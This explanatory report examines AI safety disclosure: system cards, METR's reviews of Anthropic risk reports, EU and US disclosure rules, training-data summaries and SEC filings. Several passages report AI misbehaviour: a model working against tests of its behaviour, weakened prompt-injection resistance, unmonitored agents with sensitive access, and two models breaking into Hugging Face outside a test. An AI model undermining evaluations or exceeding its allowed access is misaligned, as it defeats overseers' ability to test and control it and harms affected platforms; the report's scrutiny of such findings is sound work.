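System cards from the leading companies contain far more about safety than most model cards. In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, examined whether readers can rely on system cards. They compared the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, but did not assess the models themselves.

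Their most serious criticism concerns results that got worse. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos 5 and found it about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research by working against attempts to test its behaviour. The model and its safeguards had also become worse at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, and the model handled self-harm less well than before.

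Anthropic included all these results in the card, but under a reassuring headline. The Simula researchers consider this the clearest case of Anthropic presenting the model more favourably than the evidence justifies. The problem is emphasis, which matters a great deal because the card is more than 300 pages long and few people read to the end. The card would score well for completeness, and nobody suggests that the figures are false.

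A standard form might help by requiring every developer to open its model card with a table of safety results for the new model and its predecessor. Readers could then see at once which results had got worse. Developers could still choose tests that make the new model look good, unless the form also specified the tests.

The researchers also found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest ability scores. Some depended on Anthropic's internal testing software, very large computing budgets or settings unavailable to customers. They found similar practices at OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 also contain safety results that had worsened, so the researchers consider this an industry-wide problem.

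Their findings on contamination, which is when a model's training data includes the questions from its tests, are more mixed. Anthropic disclosed more about this than OpenAI or Google did, and more about how its model compared with competitors' models. But it left out some details that its earlier cards had included. A fixed field for those details would have made the omissions obvious. Without one, a team of researchers had to read several very long documents to find them.

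They also criticised Anthropic for adding a safeguard that weakens the model's performance on advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. Even if a company describes such a measure in a system card, most of the people it affects may not know about it.

### Risk reports and the people who checked them

Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed several of these reports in 2026. Its reviews are especially useful because METR saw material that Anthropic left out of the public versions, so it could judge more than whether a report was clear and complete.

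METR's verdicts varied even between documents that the same company produced within a few months. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, found the evidence generally clear but several of the supporting claims weak. In May, METR (2026) was much more critical of a section in Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risk that a model could automate research and development. It judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low.

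Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much about the overall risk. Anthropic had also counted one person's missing answer as a "no". This is a small error, but one answer can matter in a small survey. A standard table with separate columns for "yes", "no" and "no answer" would probably have prevented the error, but it would not have made the survey larger or its questions better.

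METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because by the time of its review it had tested the model itself and nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in any key field. On the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, METR would probably have disagreed. It published one review of the original report and another that took account of changes it said it expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

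The next report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, was highly structured. Its section on misalignment (the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend) takes up more than 65 pages. Anthropic divides its argument into eight numbered claims, such as that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and breaks several of these into smaller claims. The section also lists limitations and includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of the assessment.

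This layout lets a critic say exactly which claim is weak, but it did not make the argument strong enough for METR. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

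They also read examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and concluded that its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the full public report could therefore have come away with too favourable a view, and no measure of the report's completeness or layout would have revealed this.

The review had limits of its own. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's comments but kept all its conclusions.

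In November METR published a review based on much wider access, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. On a form with a single entry for overall risk, Anthropic and METR could both have chosen "low", which would have hidden their disagreements about the reasons for that verdict and about how close the models were to the danger level.

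This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is close to the one in Ding's model of disclosure, in which a laboratory stays silent for fear of speeding up a rival. The explanation is also convenient, and readers cannot test it without seeing what Anthropic removed.

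However, METR and Anthropic had agreed that METR could disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Like a form entry for "tested, result withheld", the table shows readers where the gaps are. It is more trustworthy than the same entry from a developer, because someone outside the company had seen the evidence.

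Anthropic's August report also contains unfavourable facts that are hard to explain as ritual. Constantin (2026), in the Next Web article *Anthropic Risk Report*, wrote that the company revealed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for 11 months, during 133 million exchanges with contractors. The company also downgraded its own verdict from February. The blogger thezvi, in a commentary with the same title, discusses further incidents, including one in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions.

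These disclosures are hard to credit to a standard form, though, because few forms would have a field for filters that someone left off, and Anthropic had to decide that the incidents were worth reporting.

### A model card with an awkward figure

OpenAI's most admired disclosure of 2026 did follow the traditional form. It was a model card, released in November with a program that estimates whether an image shows child sexual abuse. Technology companies, governments and charities use such programs to filter uploads and decide which cases to investigate first. The programs are important for finding new images, because older software can recognise only those that somebody has already identified.

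The card covers the usual subjects, such as the program's design, intended use, data and performance. It also breaks down the results by the estimated age, race and sex of the people in the images. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, highlight that the program's main signal correctly flagged about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black people, but between 84.5% and 90.3% of those tagged with other racial groups.

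Out of 1,000 abuse images in each group, the program would miss about 387 of those tagged as Black and 97 to 155 in each of the other groups. If the test images resemble those in real cases, the program is two and a half to four times as likely to miss abuse of Black children as abuse of other children.

Margaret Mitchell, one of the writers who praised the card, led the original proposal for model cards, in which breaking down results by group was central. A card with the same headings and only an overall detection rate would have looked just as complete, but readers would not have known about the disparity.

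The form only partly explains OpenAI's disclosure, though. Anyone could have used it since 2018, yet Rodriguez and colleagues report that the makers of other such classifiers do not publish model cards, and think fear of criticism and legal liability is a major obstacle. Without those cards, nobody can tell whether OpenAI's classifier is better or worse than its competitors, and only OpenAI has to defend its figures, because only it has published them.

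Rodriguez and colleagues sensibly credited OpenAI for making the disparity visible, while also expecting it to investigate the causes and show improvement. If readers had simply condemned the company, other developers would have had another reason to stay silent.

The accuracy of the figures is harder to establish than their usefulness. OpenAI trained and tested the program on restricted data from past cases, through a partnership with the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Possessing such images is a crime in most of the world, so ordinary researchers could not repeat the test even if OpenAI published all its code. Only an organisation with legal access to the images could check the 61.3% figure.

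## When the form is required or checked by outsiders

Governments can require developers to fill in a form, penalize false answers, and have the answers verified. A developer that has never tested its model's knowledge of biology can write "Assessed, no significant concerns" in the field for biological tests if the form is merely required. A penalty makes that answer risky, but only if somebody discovers that it is false. An outside verifier would discover this by asking for the test logs, which don't exist.

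Most current rules on AI documentation impose a duty and some kind of penalty, but few guarantee that anyone will check the answers.

| Rule | Duty | Maximum penalty | Verification | Who can read the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU model documentation | Yes, but the standard form is optional | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Possible, at the European Commission's choice | Regulators on request; business customers see parts of it |
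| EU training-data summary | Yes, on a set template | The same | The same | Everyone |
| California AB 2013, on training data | Yes, with no template | Probably $2,500 per violation | None | Everyone |
| California SB 53, on safety | Yes, with no template | $1 million per violation | None required | Everyone, except that incident reports go to the state |

### The European Union's two forms

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, to document how they built each model. The European Union's voluntary *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) includes a form for this. Companies that sign the code promise to record everything the form covers and to keep old versions of their documentation for ten years, but they may use their own layout.

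The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* is much more structured than Mitchell and colleagues' model card. It has tick boxes for types of data, suggested lengths for prose answers and rules for rounding figures. It also states who may see each item. For example, the AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, can obtain a model's number of parameters (the values it learned in training) to two significant figures. A business that builds products on the model sees only a range, such as 50 to 100 billion.

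The form has no field for the results of safety tests. The closest fields cover restricted uses and how a company looked for illegal material and bias in its training data. Safety documentation is in a separate chapter of the code, which applies to models that pose "systemic risk". According to Chae and colleagues, Europe's safety disclosure rules mainly apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, while California's start at 10²⁶. Most of the popular open-weight models whose cards they studied are probably too small for either.

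Companies don't have to publish the completed form. The AI Office can see it only by making a request with a legal basis and a purpose, and business customers get the parts meant for them. Hardly anyone will therefore see the blanks that are supposed to embarrass a developer into answering.

The second European form is a public summary of training data. Companies must complete it on a template that the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls a "common minimal baseline". The summary is meant to help people such as copyright holders enforce their rights without exposing trade secrets, so it covers many kinds of data in little technical detail.

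The European Commission gained the power to enforce both duties with fines on August 2, 2026. From that date it can also demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation and order a company to reduce a risk, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Under *Article 101*, as published by the Commission, it can fine a company that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, or one that answers a request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million.

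The Commission can also check what companies tell it by commissioning independent evaluations of a model, with access to the source code, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. It does not have to evaluate every model. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

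Much may therefore depend on tips from outside. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 高 (2026) reports for the Chinese news outlet Yicai that the Commission has opened channels for complaints from the public, businesses that build on the models, and whistleblowers. Whistleblowers are especially valuable for checking safety claims because employees can see test logs that customers cannot. The article also reports that in July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, acting on their own outside a test environment, had broken into the Hugging Face platform. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

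### American laws on data and safety

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to post a summary of their training datasets, including whether these contain personal information or copyrighted material. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces how lawmakers made the required disclosure less detailed as the bill moved through the legislature. After objections about feasibility and trade secrets, they replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary". They later allowed developers to give the number of data points in general ranges.

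The law names no agency to enforce it and does not provide for checking the answers. Shen and colleagues expect the state to use its general law against unfair competition, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a false summary were worth $20 million to a developer, a single $2,500 penalty would not deter the developer even if exposure were certain. If the fine were $600 million, roughly the scale of the European example, lying would be unprofitable if the chance of exposure were above one in 30.

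In California, honest disclosure may even cost a company more than silence, since admitting that it used copyrighted books gives the writers a reason to sue. Shen and colleagues point out that a developer might rationally ignore AB 2013 because doing so carries the smaller risk.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all posted descriptions of their training data. OpenAI's is short and lists broad categories, such as publicly available data and data from partners. Google published one brief statement for services ranging from advertising to its Gemini models, and acknowledges in it that its datasets may include copyrighted material and personal information. Anthropic gave the most detail. But an author can't use any of these descriptions to find out whether a company trained on a particular book. Shen and colleagues argue that the author would need to be able to submit the book and get a yes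 or no.

California's safety law, SB 53, requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outsiders were involved. They can include this information in a system card. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't require outsiders to check the summaries. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires developers to publish safety frameworks and is enforced with fines. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

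From 2028, an Illinois law, SB 315, will require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year. No other state has required this.

Outside auditors may come sooner through voluntary commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised the White House that they will each hire one by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start without a common standard. Auditors who review internal controls may also check only that procedures exist, as Michael Power warned.

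The nearest American equivalent to a compulsory model card was in health care. From January 2025, makers of certified health-record software had to give hospitals access to 31 facts about each predictive model they supplied, including how they had tested it for accuracy and fairness. In December 2025 the US health department proposed dropping the requirement to reduce the burden on software makers.

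### What AI companies did before and after the fines

The EU's training-data summary is the best available test of a compulsory template for AI developers, though it covers data rather than safety tests.

The duty began on August 2, 2025, a year before fines begin. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI and found none (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). Companies have until August 2027 for models already on the market when the duty began, but many large developers had since released newer ones. The researchers found four summaries from smaller developers and a document for Microsoft's Phi-4 model that resembled the template.

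They marked all five documents against 242 criteria. The transparency score covers how clear, complete, consistent and correct the information is, and the usefulness score covers how easily people can find, understand and use it.

| Developer and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | 93% (A) | 97% (A+) |
| SpeakLeash, Bielik | 88% (B+) | 71% (C+) |
| Bria AI, Bria 3.2 | 87% (B+) | 95% (A) |
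| Hugging Face, SmolLM3 | 83% (B+) | 86% (B+) |
| Microsoft, Phi-4 | 33% (D) | 25% (F) |

Microsoft's document included a question about whether the company had used public data. Microsoft answered that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information", which doesn't say whether it had. Blankvoort and colleagues were unsure whether Microsoft meant the document as its official summary, so Microsoft's grades may be a little unfair.

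Bria's high marks also need careful interpretation. The company trained its model only on licensed data, and the template requires relatively little information about such data, so Bria's form was easier to complete. Although the researchers included correctness among their criteria, they scored the published documents without inspecting the training data.

The researchers would have preferred a stricter template. Many answers are free text, so developers gave the same kind of information in different ways, which made the summaries harder to compare. Hugging Face also left out one field about synthetic data and put its contents in the next field, an error that validation software could have caught.

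More summaries appeared as the fines approached. Maynard's *EU AI Act Training Transparency* found that seven developers had used the template for 11 models. Google, Meta and OpenAI were now among them, but Anthropic, Mistral and xAI were still missing. On the day the fines began, Blankvoort and Pandit's laboratory in Dublin, the AI Accountability Lab, published its next count, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. It found that Anthropic and Mistral had by then published summaries too.

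The rise from five documents to 39 suggests that the threat of fines worked where the duty alone had not. However, there was no comparison group, and some companies may have needed time to understand the rules. Google and OpenAI told journalists in January that they were still working on this. Compliance also remained patchy. In *GPAI Training Transparency*, the AI Accountability Lab keeps a running list of models whose summaries it could not find, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and several of Google's Gemini models.

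Even the published summaries were very hard to find. The law requires companies to provide them alongside the model, but the laboratory found some almost by accident, and OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act. A company can meet a duty to publish in this way and still reach very few readers.

### Clinical trial results

Medicine has a longer record of compulsory disclosure and offers an analogy for AI. US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of finishing. Nicholas DeVito and colleagues at the University of Oxford checked 4,209 trials whose results were due, and reported in The Lancet in 2020 that sponsors had posted results for 41% of them on time and 64% overall.

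The law allowed fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not yet imposed one, so sponsors could reasonably doubt that they would be fined.

The same register's software made people complete nearly every enforced field when they registered a trial. Rejecting incomplete registrations works because the sponsor wants its registration accepted. The software can't put the same pressure on a sponsor that has finished its trial and dislikes the results. An AI developer is in a similar position once it has released a model, so a regulator would have more influence if the disclosure were due before release.

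### AI incidents in company filings

Company filings are a test of whether a legal duty to disclose risks, backed by penalties, is enough to produce a good record of what goes wrong with AI. Companies listed on US stock exchanges must describe their important risks to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and they face legal liability for misleading investors.

In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) matched 307 reports of harm from a public database of AI incidents to 21 listed companies. They then searched each company's filings for the following 12 months.

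| What the filings contained | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A description of the specific incident | 4 |
| Only a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit or investigation | 3 |
| General language about that kind of technology or harm | 278 |
| Nothing related | 22 |

Even the general language matched both the technology and the kind of harm in only 84 of the 278 cases. To check that their searches had missed nothing, the researchers read all the relevant filings for 40 incidents in full and found no further disclosures.

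The few incidents that companies disclosed mostly had financial or legal consequences. Zillow, a property company, reported an effect of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million in connection with Cruise, its self-driving taxi business. Companies specifically disclosed only two of the 42 most severe incidents, but the numbers are too small to tell whether severity affects disclosure.

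The companies may have complied with the law, which requires them to disclose only what a reasonable investor would consider important. An injury to one person may not affect the value of Alphabet or Meta, which together account for more than half of the 307 incidents. The database relies on media reports, so it leaves out failures that never became public.

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) used a test that was easier to pass. They checked whether a company's filings mentioned the type of risk, even if they didn't mention the incident. For half of 1,901 incidents, the company disclosed that type of risk neither beforehand nor in its next regular filing. Companies first mentioned the type of risk after the incident in only 5% of cases, so they rarely seem to have added a risk because it had just caused harm.

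Filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media or to democracy. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and Alphabet's filings covered that type of risk. That same month, changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%, but the filings included no comparable risk.

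These percentages depend on how finely one divides the risks. Allmendinger and colleagues used 24 types, and found no matching disclosure for 50% of incidents. With seven broader categories, the share falls to 42%. Even if any mention of an AI harm counted as a match, it would be 26%.

The most likely explanation is that companies write for the readers the law is meant to inform. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) point out that investors need to know about a company's finances, while governments and campaigners need to know about its effects on people. If developers had to report only what might cost them money, a safety form could leave out most of the harm, even with good fields and heavy penalties.

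*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping disclosure aimed at investors but having the SEC specify which AI incidents companies must report, including systematic model failures and major outages, much as it did for cyberattacks in 2023. This would make it harder for a company to treat a serious failure as unimportant. But a harm spread thinly across society could still go unreported, as in the Turkish case. Allmendinger and colleagues therefore favour requiring a company to report its effects on other people, whether or not these affect the company's own finances.

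### Objections to compulsory forms

The work involved is the weakest of the usual objections, at least for large companies. The suggested lengths on the EU's documentation form add up to about 3,000 words. Gathering the facts takes longer than writing them down, but small developers published the first training-data summaries when the six best-known companies had published none. Small teams may still need help, and Apertus's developers told Blankvoort and colleagues that a published scoring scheme could make the template easier to complete.

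Enforcing a disclosure rule costs more than the paperwork. Shen and colleagues report that the FDA has struggled to enforce even food labeling rules, despite having many scientists on its staff. When it tested random samples in 1994, 48% of products had inaccurate labels for vitamin A and C content, and it later stopped random sampling. A regulator with few AI experts would be unlikely to do better, but it could verify a small number of important claims.

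Trade secrets are a more serious concern. xAI sued in federal court in 2025 to block AB 2013, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" that would show competitors how it trains its models. It also complained that the law does not make clear how the information would help consumers. Shen and colleagues largely accept the second complaint because a broad summary may be too vague for the public to use, but they conclude that disclosure rules need better aims and more precise requirements.

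Giving different readers different levels of access can protect many secrets. Under the European code, the AI Office gets an exact figure and a customer gets a range. Officials must keep what they learn confidential. But journalists and rival companies cannot spot what is missing. A developer could instead say publicly what it has withheld, as METR did after Anthropic removed evidence from its review. SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but the developer must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

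The same rule and STREAM's provision for showing sensitive details only to an independent body both address much of the security objection. Confidential disclosure still carries risk, because a government office holding the details of several companies' models would be an attractive target for spies.

Compulsory forms also go out of date. California's AB 2013 took effect two years after the legislature first considered it in January 2024, and by then the leading companies had replaced their models several times. To avoid this problem, EU law requires only a published, "sufficiently detailed" summary and leaves the template to the AI Office, so officials can change a field without new legislation. The fixed computing thresholds are harder to defend, since a developer that finds a more efficient way to train a dangerous model might stay below them.

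Requiring disclosure can also make honest warnings less informative. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research on cybersecurity which found that companies that disclosed a risk of attack were more likely to suffer one later. The link weakened after the SEC issued guidance in 2011, because companies began to mention the risk whether or not they were particularly exposed. Something similar may be happening with AI. In 2023, 12% of S&P 500 companies named it as an important risk, and by 2025 the share was 72%.

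Food companies have reacted in much the same way to allergen rules. Shen and colleagues note that reports of sesame in food increased after companies were required to disclose it, because a company is less likely to be penalized for listing too much than too little. An AI developer could protect itself by warning of every conceivable danger, but users would then not learn which dangers its tests had found.

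Requiring companies to disclose facts about the past is a partial remedy, since a company cannot copy its competitors' test results as easily as their warnings. Allmendinger and colleagues mention that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. Those records included citations from government inspectors, so the operators were disclosing facts that the inspectors had already established. The researchers also cite an AI case in which developers narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit made those gaps public. Those results came from outsiders' measurements, not from a form the developers filled in.
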